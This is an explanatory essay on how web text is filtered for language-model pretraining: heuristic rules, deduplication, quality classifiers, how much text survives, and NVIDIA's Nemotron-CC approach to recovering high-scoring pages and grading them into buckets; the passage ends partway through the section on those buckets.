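# Recovering text that pretraining filters discard

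## How web text is filtered for pretraining and how much is lost

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and most open datasets of web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots dating back to 2007. Almost no one trains on the archive unfiltered. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built one of the first large datasets from it, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). They found that most of the text extracted from the archive was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates.

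Dataset builders therefore pass the crawl through a series of steps, each of which discards some of it. They extract the text from the HTML, keep the pages in the language they want, remove duplicates, apply hand-written rules, and finally keep the pages that a trained model ranks highest. The order varies a little. In one widely used pipeline, about 2% of the tokens remain. Much of the other 98% is junk or in another language, but some of it is good text.

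Whether a step helps is an empirical matter. The usual test is to train two models that differ only in their data and give both the same exams. One common exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question, so a model that guesses gets 25%. Another measure is the CORE score, which averages accuracy over 22 tasks after rescaling each task so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect paper gives 1:

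score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

So 62.5% accuracy on a four-option task becomes 0.5. Papers usually multiply the average by 100. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) introduced CORE as part of DCLM, a contest in which the model and training recipe stay fixed and only the data vary. CORE's tasks were chosen to give a steady signal even for small models. MMLU is less useful for comparing data at that scale, because small models tend to score near 25% whatever data they were trained on. The contest's raw data is DCLM-Pool, the text of every Common Crawl snapshot from before 2023, which comes to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

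### Extraction, language and duplicates

Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps a lot of menus and boilerplate. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English dataset. They got a better model when they extracted the main text from the raw HTML with a dedicated tool instead of using the supplied text. Li and colleagues saw the same effect: CORE rose from 20.7 with the supplied text to 24.1 or 24.5, depending on the tool. That is a bigger gain than the 2.7 points (from 27.5 to 30.2) that their best quality classifier added at the same model size.

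A small classifier then gives each page a probability of being in English, and the builders choose a cut-off. Raffel and colleagues required 0.99, while Penedo and colleagues, using a different classifier, required 0.65.

Deduplication has to catch near-copies as well as exact ones, but comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take too long. The standard method is MinHash, which computes a set of hash values (short numeric fingerprints) from all the runs of five consecutive words on each page. The probability that two pages match on any one value equals their similarity *s*, the share of five-word runs they have in common. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 values per page, in 14 groups of 8, and treated two pages as duplicates if all 8 values matched in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and practically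 100% when it is 0.9.

The FineWeb team first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against each other, starting from the newest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot, one on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and the other on 171 billion tokens that had been removed, after deduplicating the removed text within itself. Surprisingly, the removed text produced the better model. The surviving text had more ads, keyword lists and bad formatting, plausibly because good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, so their older copies are removed as duplicates, while junk pages appear in fewer crawls. One copy of the good text remained in the dataset, but it no longer had the extra weight that its many copies had given it. The team ended up deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, compared with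 4 trillion under the global method.

### The rules

Rule-based filters, also called heuristic filters, are tests that can be written in a line or two of code. Two sets of them appear in almost every pipeline that filters web text for pretraining.

Raffel and colleagues filtered C4 with blunt rules. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, which removes menus and buttons. They dropped every page that had fewer than five sentences, contained a curly bracket (common in program code and rare in prose), or included any word from a list of obscenities. The obscenity rule removed a larger share of text in African American Language than in other English.

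*Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) gives the other set, written for DeepMind's language model Gopher. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. Hash signs or ellipses may not exceed one for every ten words. The page must also contain at least two of eight very common words, or stop words (*the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have*, *with*), because some pages classified as English contain no coherent English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the approach to other languages, adds that a lack of stop words can also indicate boilerplate or a misclassified language. Other Gopher rules measure repetition. In a typical current version, a page fails if its most frequent two-word phrase takes up more than 20% of its characters.

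All of these tests measure easily counted features that tend to accompany bad text, but good text can have them too. A programming tutorial contains curly brackets. Song lyrics have short lines, no full stops and a refrain, so they can fail three kinds of rule at once. Some rules discard a good page because of the text around its main content. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that deletes stray lines, such as "3 likes" or navigation buttons, and discards the whole document if this removes more than 5% of it.

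Penedo and colleagues are among the few who measured how much text individual rules remove. The C4 punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of all tokens, but it also gave the largest boost of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short text. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% and helped a little. They decided that 30% was too much to lose and looked for a gentler rule. To find one, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of that 2013 snapshot and looked for values at which the worse version dominated. Their replacement drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens. Together with two more rules found in the same way, it raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

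An experiment like this measures the net effect of a rule. If a rule removes a great deal of junk and a fair amount of good text, the average goes up, but we can't tell from the result how much good text was lost. Rules also miss low-quality text. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used a language model to label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents, which had already passed all the rules. After some manual correction, 14% of the lines were still labeled low-quality.

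The rules are old for the field, but people still use them. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps the Gopher thresholds essentially unchanged, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) uses the Gopher rules and some of FineWeb's to build a dataset of European Portuguese.

### The quality classifiers

The last step replaces hand-written tests with a trained model that scores each page by how similar it is to examples chosen as good. Two such classifiers have become standard.

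To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the large language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt specified grade-school and middle-school level to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Running Llama on all of FineWeb would have taken far too much computation, so they trained a much smaller model to predict its ratings. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers that represent its content, and a linear regression turns those numbers into a score. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A test model trained on 350 billion tokens of the result scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for one trained on FineWeb without this selection. The selection also shifted the subject matter toward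 education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel.

Li and colleagues built the DCLM classifier on a different idea of quality. Its good examples are instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Its other examples are a random sample of web pages that had passed the rules. The classifier is very simple and fast, and uses little more than single words and pairs of neighboring words. It keeps the 10% of pages it scores highest.

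The choice of examples greatly affects the CORE score, which was 35.7 with Wikipedia as the model of good text and 41.0 with the instruction data and forum posts. Li and colleagues also found that people's ratings of quality were of limited value in picking useful training text. "High-scoring" and "low-scoring" are therefore safer terms than "good" and "bad", because a low score means that a page doesn't resemble the examples one team chose.

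Li and colleagues also tried looser cut-offs, but CORE fell to 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%. These results are the main evidence for filtering so strictly. But the test was a short training run of 138 billion tokens on a pool of 7.85 trillion. Even the strictest cut left about enough text to train on without repeating any, so the test didn't measure the disadvantage of a smaller dataset.

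### How much is left

To prepare for testing what happens without a filter, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the DCLM filters to a random sample of DCLM-Pool in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They report the share of tokens that remains. Li and colleagues had earlier reported the share of documents that remains after the same pipeline, and the table shows both.

| Filter | Tokens left | Documents left |
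|---|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% | – |
| Repetition only | 45.3% | – |
| Stop words only | 50.4% | – |
| Whole rule-based stage | 13% | 19.9% |
| Rules and deduplication | – | 13.7% |
| Rules, deduplication and classifier | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The two columns don't match exactly, probably in part because a tokenizer trained mostly on English splits text in other languages into more tokens, so non-English pages make up a larger share of tokens than of documents. The pages that pass the rules and deduplication, before the classifier is applied, form a public pool called DCLM-RefinedWeb. It is a common starting point for finding other uses for low-scoring text.

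Language identification accounts for much of the loss. It alone removes 71.8% of the tokens, while the whole rule-based stage removes 87%. An English model loses little from this, and the pages can go into datasets for other languages, so "98% discarded" overstates the waste. It is fairer to count only the text identified as English, which is 28.2% of the original tokens. About 7% of that text survives all the filtering, or 2.1% of the original tokens. The other rules remove more than half of the English text, and deduplication and the classifier then keep about a sixth of the remainder.

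The stop-word figure needs the same correction. The list is English, so the half of the web that fails the rule includes pages written in ordinary Russian or other languages. In the pipeline of *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the same rule removed only 0.05% of tokens, presumably because earlier steps had already removed the non-English pages. The Gopher rules on length, symbols and word shape each removed less than 2%.

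Stricter or looser filtering changes how much text is kept, though less than one might expect. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that 23% of documents remain after its filtering rules are applied. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a dataset whose pages are labeled for quality rather than removed based on a classifier score, yet it still holds only 23.6 billion documents from a crawl of more than 250 billion pages.

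### How small errors add up

None of these figures shows how many good pages were lost, because someone would first have to decide which pages were good. A hypothetical example can still show how the loss could grow.

A page has to pass every rule, so small error rates compound. If ten rules each wrongly drop 3% of good pages, and their mistakes are independent, then 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of good pages survive and 26% are lost. If each rule wrongly drops 8%, about 43% survive (0.92¹⁰) and 57% are lost. Any one of these rules would seem nearly harmless if checked alone. Pipelines can also have more than ten rules. *FLUX* has seven quality tests and thirteen repetition tests, in addition to others, and twenty rules with a 3% error rate would lose 46% of good pages.

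The assumption that the rules err independently is doubtful. If all ten rules made their mistakes on the same pages, the loss would be 3%, and if no two rules erred on the same page, it would be 30%. Real cascades lie somewhere between, and there is some evidence of heavy overlap. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the English, repetition and stop-word filters would together have left 6.4% of the tokens (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504) if they had worked independently. The full set of rules, which includes these three and several more, left 13%. These figures cover both junk and good text, so they don't prove that the mistakes overlap, but it would be odd if they didn't.

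When the rules' mistakes overlap, the total loss is smaller but more concentrated. Suppose the average error stays at 3% per rule, but all the mistakes fall on lyrics and other verse, which make up a tenth of the good pages. Each rule then drops 30% of the verse. Ten rules together lose just under 10% of the good pages, compared with 26% if the mistakes were spread evenly, but they remove 97% of the verse. An average over benchmarks that don't test verse would hardly change.

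### Why the loss matters now

A strict filter does little harm as long as there is more crawled text than anyone can train on, but that surplus is shrinking. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most commonly cited estimate. It put the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, and expected language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Mohri and colleagues still used that paper in 2026, with a range of 200 to 500 trillion tokens.

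The exact years are uncertain. Epoch AI, the institute that published the estimate, predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on a count of about 10 trillion tokens. It later moved the date to 2028 after changing its method and its view of what counts as usable. The stock of usable text also grows more slowly than the web. Pew Research Center cites 2026 work by Dolezal and colleagues that puts the AI-written share of new web pages at 35%.

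Filtered text is already in short supply. Li and colleagues count 3.8 trillion tokens in their final dataset, but only about 1 trillion are unique, meaning they remain after all near-duplicates are removed. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) report 0.2 trillion unique tokens for FineWeb-Edu. By comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens.

A developer can make up the difference by repeating text, with each full pass called an epoch. Su and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four epochs, compared with training on fresh text. Four epochs over the unique text in the DCLM dataset provide 4 trillion tokens, and four over FineWeb-Edu's provide less than 1 trillion. Training on 15 trillion tokens of web text alone, within four epochs, would require 3.75 trillion unique tokens, nearly four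 times what the DCLM filters leave.

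## Nemotron-CC: sparing high-scoring pages from the rules and combining three classifiers

NVIDIA built the Nemotron-CC dataset to provide enough web text for long training runs. Su and colleagues, who describe the dataset, accept that strict filtering raises benchmark scores, but they argue that keeping only about a tenth of the crawl leaves too little text for a long run. A run of 1 trillion tokens can take all its web text from DCLM without repeating any. Their own run of 15 trillion tokens used 7.2 trillion from the crawl. To get that many from DCLM, they would have had to train on its unique text about seven times, or on FineWeb-Edu's 36 times.

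That repetition hurts less than the four-epoch rule of thumb suggests, if the training recipe changes with it. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text each. One pass over fresh text gave a CORE score of 55.0, and ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 48.9. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights toward zero and makes memorization harder, raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. That beat a single pass over DCLM-RefinedWeb, the pool ten times as large from which the DCLM classifier selects pages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where repeating a strictly filtered subset still helped well past four epochs.

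So a small dataset can be usefully repeated more than Su and colleagues assumed. But fresh high-scoring text still beat repeated high-scoring text by 2.7 points, and Fang and colleagues expect heavy repetition to do worse than the larger pool once data is much scarcer than computing power. More high-scoring text would help in either case, and NVIDIA looked for it among the pages the earlier steps throw away.

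### How much high-scoring text the rules removed

Su and colleagues counted the tokens that remained in 13 Common Crawl snapshots under three treatments, all after deduplication. They compared Trafilatura, which the FineWeb team used, with jusText. Both tools extract the main text from a page's HTML. A page counts as high-scoring here if the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives it at least 3 out of 5.

| Extractor and filtering | All tokens | High-scoring tokens | High-scoring share |
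|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura, with rules | 994B | 80B | 8.0% |
| jusText, with rules | 1,380B | 104B | 7.5% |
| jusText, no rules | 1,804B | 127B | 7.0% |

Switching to jusText added 24 billion high-scoring tokens, and dropping the rules added another 23 billion. The high-scoring share fell slightly each time, but this didn't worry the team because developers can choose later how much low-scoring text to train on.

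The two jusText rows also show that the rules barely separate high-scoring text from the rest. The rules removed 23 of 127 billion high-scoring tokens, or 18%, and 401 of the other 1,677 billion, or 24%. Deleting the same amount of text by picking pages at random would have removed 23.5% of each group.

Reflection, an AI company, gives a general measure for this in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

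efficiency = (average score of the kept text − average score of all the text) / share of tokens removed

Random deletion has an expected efficiency of 0. If each high-scoring token counts as 1 and every other token as 0, NVIDIA's rules have an efficiency of 0.021. A filter that removed the same amount of text but no high-scoring pages would reach 0.092, so the rules achieved about 23% of the maximum possible efficiency.

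That figure is a little unfair to the hand-written rules, because NVIDIA's filters end with a perplexity filter, which drops pages that a small language model trained on Wikipedia and books predicts poorly, and the counts don't show which filter removed what. The FineWeb-Edu score is also a narrow measure. Most ordinary pages score below 3, so the table counts removing a decent travel blog as just as much of a success as removing a spam page.

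The average loss is 18%, but particular kinds of text can lose much more. Reflection applied the standard Gopher thresholds to the web pages on mathematics, code and science that it had selected for its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group, for a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the unique text in the model's training data. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one cause of these mistakes. A common rule drops pages with too few alphabetic characters because they are usually garbled, but pages full of formulas also have few.

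### Applying the rules only to low-scoring pages

NVIDIA's remedy is to score every page with the classifiers first, then apply the rules and the perplexity filter only to pages that scored low. A high-scoring page stays in the dataset whatever its punctuation or word lengths. This order takes more compute, because the classifiers have to run on pages that the rules would have removed with much less computation.

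To test this, Su and colleagues trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Each model got 73% of its tokens from the crawl and 27% from the same blend of books, papers, code and other sources. The last column shows the average score on eight other tests, mostly of common sense and school science.

| Crawl text | MMLU | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura, rules on all pages | 55.4 | 60.6 |
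| jusText, rules on all pages | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, no rules | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText, rules on low-scoring pages only | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Sparing the high-scoring pages raises MMLU by 3.4 points over the version that uses jusText and applies the rules to all pages. The low-scoring text is the same in both versions, so only the 23 billion spared tokens differ. Su and colleagues instead point to the 2-point MMLU gain over the version with no rules, but that comparison keeps the high-scoring text the same, so the gain comes from applying the rules to the low-scoring pages. On the other eight tests, all four models are within 0.6 points of each other.

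I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the 3.4-point gain. NVIDIA's team apparently ran each setting only once, since they report four experiments for four settings, which is understandable when a run occupies 1,024 GPUs for about 40 hours. Scores can vary between runs even on the same data. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports CORE scores of 27.7, 28.5 and 29.6 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained three times on identical data. MMLU can vary much more early in training. Two of the paper's 7-billion-parameter models saw nearly the same pages for 138 billion tokens, and one scored 33.6 and the other 43.5. In runs twice as long, the corresponding scores were 52.3 and 51.4. NVIDIA's runs were longer still, so their noise is probably smaller. It is safer to conclude only that the exemption does no visible harm and leaves 22% more high-scoring text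 to train on.

It is also unclear how consistently NVIDIA uses the exemption. NVIDIA's blog post *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining* describes 28 rules and a perplexity filter that process all documents before any classifier scores them. *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, NVIDIA's documentation of a later version, lists no rules and puts the classifiers directly after deduplication. A developer who follows the blog post would lose the text that the exemption was meant to save, while one who follows the documentation would be closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth.

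The delivery company Meituan exempts pages by subject instead. In *CuraWeb*, a small model labels each page's topic, and pages on mathematics, science or code skip the rules. The team also dropped five rules and loosened three others. The new rules kept 87.3% of 39.1 billion pages, whereas the original rules would have kept 32.6%. The new rules still removed between 5% and 10% of the good pages in a sample the team checked. Much of the filtering has moved from the rules to a second stage, which removes about a third of the surviving pages based on a model's scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety.

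The two exemptions protect different pages. A clumsily written page about algebra might be exempt only at Meituan, while a high-scoring history page would be exempt only at NVIDIA. Song lyrics would rarely qualify for either exemption.

### Combining text extractors

Exempting high-scoring pages from the filter rules doesn't recover text that the extractor has already dropped. jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps those that resemble running prose, based on their length, links and stop words, so it tends to drop tables and code. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists and tables, while Resiliparse, the extractor for DCLM, uses simpler and faster rules.

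Li, Gardner and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same crawl and put each output through the DCLM filters. Of the pages that passed at least once, only 39% passed with more than one extractor, so for most of these pages the result depended on which extractor was used. They therefore tried keeping every page that passed with any of the three.

| Extractor | Share the classifier keeps | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
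|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | top 11% | 386B | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse, looser cut-off | top 18% | 650B | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three | top 11% | 565B | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three, looser for two | top 11%, 15% and 15% | 662B | 47.6 | 50.8 |

Combining the extractors raised the yield by as much as 71%, or 58% after another round of deduplication. The second and fourth rows are useful to compare because they have about the same amount of text. Lowering the cut-off for one extractor reduced MMLU by 5.5 points, while combining three extractors reduced it by 2.1. These are single runs too, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because a page can miss the cut-off simply because one tool extracted it badly.

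The same team also ran the most direct test of NVIDIA's argument, though on a very small scale. They trained 1-billion-parameter models for a fixed number of tokens and shrank the pool of text. With the full pool, where the Resiliparse model went through its data 3.6 times, combining extractors made no clear difference. With a quarter of the pool, the Resiliparse model repeated its data 15 times and scored 30.8 on CORE, while the models with the largest combined datasets repeated theirs about nine times and scored 33.5.

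Li, Gardner and colleagues found less support for NVIDIA's choice of jusText. They trained models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9% when Resiliparse extracted the text, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model that had seen none of these pages scored 1.1%, so jusText had discarded nearly everything that made them useful. In their tests jusText also left slightly less text than Trafilatura after filtering, the opposite of what NVIDIA found. The two teams used different filters, which evidently affect how much of each extractor's text remains.

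Another option is a better extractor. *Dripper* (2025) replaces the hand-written extraction rules with a small language model. A model trained on the text it extracted was about 1% more accurate on average than one trained on Trafilatura's.

### Accepting a page if any of three classifiers ranks it highly

NVIDIA's other change was to combine classifiers. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers each accept around a tenth of the crawl, and Su and colleagues suspected that they accept different documents. In one snapshot from 2021, at least one of the two accepted 11.4 million documents. Both accepted only 10.1% of these, while 35.4% were accepted only by FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 54.4% only by DCLM's.

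The 20 most frequent sites in the FineWeb-Edu selection include Encyclopedia Britannica, NASA and Wikipedia, while the top 20 in the DCLM selection include LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a large fan fiction archive.

NVIDIA's team combined three classifiers for the final dataset. One is DCLM's. The team trained the other two the same way as FineWeb-Edu's, except that the models Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B rated the example pages. The team left out FineWeb-Edu's own classifier because it was trained on Llama 3's ratings, which caused a license problem. Each classifier ranks all the pages and sorts them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three numbers. If DCLM's classifier puts a page in the top 5%, the page gets a 19 even if the other two put it near the bottom.

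NVIDIA's method needs only one classifier to accept a page, whereas a cascade needs every filter to accept it. Suppose that each of three classifiers accepts half of the good pages and 3% of the junk, and that their mistakes are independent. If all three must accept a page, 12.5% of the good pages survive (0.5³) and almost no junk does. If one is enough, 87.5% of the good pages survive (1 − 0.5³), along with about 9% of the junk (1 − 0.97³).

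The method's gain depends on how often the classifiers disagree. Su and colleagues report that the three accept 11%, 9% and 14% of the tokens individually, and 25% combined. The combined share would be 34% if their selections never overlapped, about 30% (1 − 0.89 × 0.91 × 0.86) if they overlapped only by chance, and 14% if the largest selection contained the other two. The selections therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but the classifiers are far from interchangeable.

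Accepting every page that any classifier accepts always gives at least as much text as the most inclusive classifier alone, so a larger selection doesn't show that the additional text is good. To test its quality, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each selection for 1 trillion tokens. The last column of the table is recalculated without one test, Social IQA.

| Classifier | Share accepted | MMLU | Nine other tests | Without Social IQA |
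|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The combination has the highest average on the nine tests, but without Social IQA, DCLM's classifier would be slightly ahead. The DCLM and Nemotron-ratings models scored about 34% on that test, where guessing among the three options gives 33%, while the other three models scored about 46%. Another model that the team trained on the DCLM dataset scored 45.6%, so I suspect that something went wrong in the evaluation.

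A tie is still a good result for NVIDIA, because the combination reaches it with more than twice as much text. A single classifier with a cut-off loose enough to accept 25% would probably do worse, but nobody has shown this for these three classifiers. Looser cut-offs lowered the DCLM team's scores, and the extractor experiment also favored combining over loosening.

### The dataset and its results

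NVIDIA applied all this to 99 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. The result contains 4.4 trillion unique tokens of original text, more than four times as many as DCLM. Another 1.9 trillion tokens come from a language model that rewrote some of the pages. There is also a smaller version, Nemotron-CC-HQ, with only the highest-scoring pages and question-and-answer pairs that the model wrote from them. Su and colleagues compared the datasets in runs of 1 trillion tokens:

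| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique original tokens | MMLU | Ten tests, with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3T | 0.2T | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 3.8T | 1.0T | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3T | 4.4T | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1.1T | 0.6T | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full Nemotron-CC dataset roughly matches DCLM's quality with four times the text, which was NVIDIA's goal. Nemotron-CC-HQ beats DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU, but almost half of Nemotron-CC-HQ is question-and-answer text, so we can't credit the classifiers or the exemption with the whole gain. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), an independent comparison, also ranks Nemotron-CC-HQ first on average. It found the strongest MMLU results in the two datasets with a lot of text resembling instructions or worked reasoning, including Nemotron-CC-HQ. DCLM remained especially strong on tests in which a model continues a passage.

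For the long training run, NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size and was trained on the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's model scored 70.3 on MMLU and Llama scored 65.3. Across all ten tests, NVIDIA's model averaged 64.7 and Llama averaged 64.2. Without MMLU, both models average 64.1, and Llama is ahead on six of the remaining nine tests.

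This shows that Nemotron-CC can support a competitive 15-trillion-token run, but it is weak evidence on whether a stricter dataset would have failed. Su and colleagues trained no model on DCLM for 15 trillion tokens, Llama's training data and recipe differ from NVIDIA's in many ways, and more than half of the tokens in NVIDIA's run came from outside the crawl. The run also left out the lowest-scoring pages, so it used less than the full 4.4 trillion tokens of original text.

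NVIDIA still uses the method. Its dataset card for Nemotron-CC-v2 lists eight more snapshots, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes adding another three. For that model, NVIDIA also recovered some pages that language identification normally removes. It translated pages from nine languages, including Chinese, Polish and Portuguese, into English and kept those the three classifiers scored highly.

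### Which text counts as worth recovering

There is a circularity here, because classifiers both define which tokens are high-quality and choose which pages to exempt from the rules. Su and colleagues report that the rules removed 18% of the high-quality tokens, but that figure leaves out any good page that the classifiers score poorly. If the rules also remove such a page, the exemption doesn't save it. Lyrics are a plausible case, since they break several rules and also have little educational value.

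Combining three classifiers would help more if they differed more. The two that NVIDIA trained both use FineWeb-Edu's example pages, rating scale and embedding model (the part that turns a page into numbers). They differ only in which language model rated the pages.

There is direct evidence that they also share a bias toward Wikipedia's style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in that style while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, from 1.17 to 1.60 with NVIDIA's Mixtral-based classifier and from 1.18 to 1.59 with NVIDIA's Nemotron-based one. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the only one they tested by subject, the average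 rose in all 26 subject areas.

Some of that rise may be deserved, because a clearer page can be more educational. But a chattier page with the same content evidently starts at a disadvantage, and part of the problem seems to come from the ratings that such classifiers are trained on. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, the raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. These were pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

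DCLM's classifier differs most from the other two because it doesn't use the embedding model or the educational ratings. One high rank is enough, so it can bring in a LiveJournal post that the other two rank low. But it still favors text that resembles answers and explanations, so a blog post that explains something has a better chance than one that tells a joke.

According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), classifier filtering improves models largely by choosing pages that are far from the bulk of the low-quality ones, rather than pages that are close to the examples of good text. This makes the classifiers' narrow examples look less damaging. If the finding holds for NVIDIA's classifiers, it is a good reason to let high-scoring pages skip the rules, since the classifier has already removed the junk the rules are meant to catch. It doesn't help a page that is worth reading but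 resembles the bulk of the web.

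## Nemotron-CC and Dolma 3: grading pages instead of cutting at one score

A quality classifier scores pages on a fine scale, but a threshold discards most of that information. DCLM keeps the top 10% of pages, so a page at the 91st percentile enters the dataset and one at the 89th doesn't, although few readers could tell them apart. The 91st-percentile page then counts exactly as much as one at the 99th. Over four epochs, the model trains on the 91st-percentile page four times and never on the 89th-percentile page.

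Developers can instead keep the score as a label and decide later how much of each kind of page to use. They sort pages into quality buckets, which are groups with similar scores, and pick a number of copies for each bucket. The number can be seven, one, zero or a fraction, where half a copy means a random half of the pages. A threshold is the special case in which the number jumps from zero to a fixed value at one score.

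In-between numbers make sense because the model learns less from each additional copy of a page. Suppose each copy is worth 80% of the previous one, and the first copy of a middling page is worth 40% of the first copy of an excellent one. The fifth copy of the excellent page is then worth 41% (0.8⁴) of its first, slightly more than the middling page, but the sixth is worth only 33%. The best plan is to use five copies of the excellent page before starting on the middling ones. The real values surely vary with the model and the length of training, so teams have run experiments to find good numbers.

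### How NVIDIA built and tested its buckets

Nemotron-CC uses three classifiers that each assign a page to one of 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, and it puts the page in the highest of the three. This moves pages upward when the classifiers disagree. If the classifiers agreed fully, bucket 19 would hold 5% of pages and buckets 0 to 11 would hold 60%. If their rankings were independent, bucket 19 would hold 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) and buckets 0 to 11 would hold 21.6% (0.6³).

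In the finished dataset, bucket 19 holds 12.6% of the tokens and buckets 0 to 11 hold 29.6%. Both figures are closer to what we would expect if the classifiers scored pages independently than if they agreed. The comparison is rough because these are shares of tokens, not pages, and the rules had already removed some low-scoring text.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a page is useful for training, so Su and colleagues tested the buckets one at a time. They took an 8-billion-parameter model partway through training, after 900 billion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more. Of those, 34% came from the bucket being tested and the rest from the model's usual mixture. They then compared average accuracy on a set of benchmarks. Twenty such tests use 1 trillion tokens in total, as many as one of NVIDIA's ordinary comparison runs.

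Only bucket 19 stood out. It did far better than every other bucket, while buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed from one another.

This result counts against strict thresholds. A page in bucket 18 is in the top 10% for at least one classifier, while a page in bucket 12 barely reaches the top 40% for the classifier that ranks it highest, yet they seem to be about equally good to train on. But the test may have been too insensitive to separate them, because each model was trained on 17 billion tokens from its bucket, less than 2% of its total training tokens. There may also be large differences within bucket 19 that a bucket this wide can't show. Su and colleagues tried only one way of forming buckets, and they say a finer method might help most at the high end of the scale.

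Using the results as a guide, they merged the 20 buckets into five groups:

| Label | Buckets | Tokens | Share | Part of the 15-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553B | 12.6% | both phases |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504B | 11.5% | first phase |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023B | 46.2% | first phase |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894B | 20.4% | none |
| Low | 0–6 | 402B | 9.2% | none |

Bucket 18 has a label of its own even though the test barely distinguished it from the six buckets below.

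### What NVIDIA did with the lower buckets

The last column of the table describes the run that NVIDIA compared with Llama 3.1. Its first phase lasted 9 trillion tokens, and 59% of them came from crawl text that scored medium, medium-high or high, including versions that a language model had rewritten. The second phase lasted 6 trillion tokens, and 31% of them came from high-scoring crawl text and its rewritten versions.

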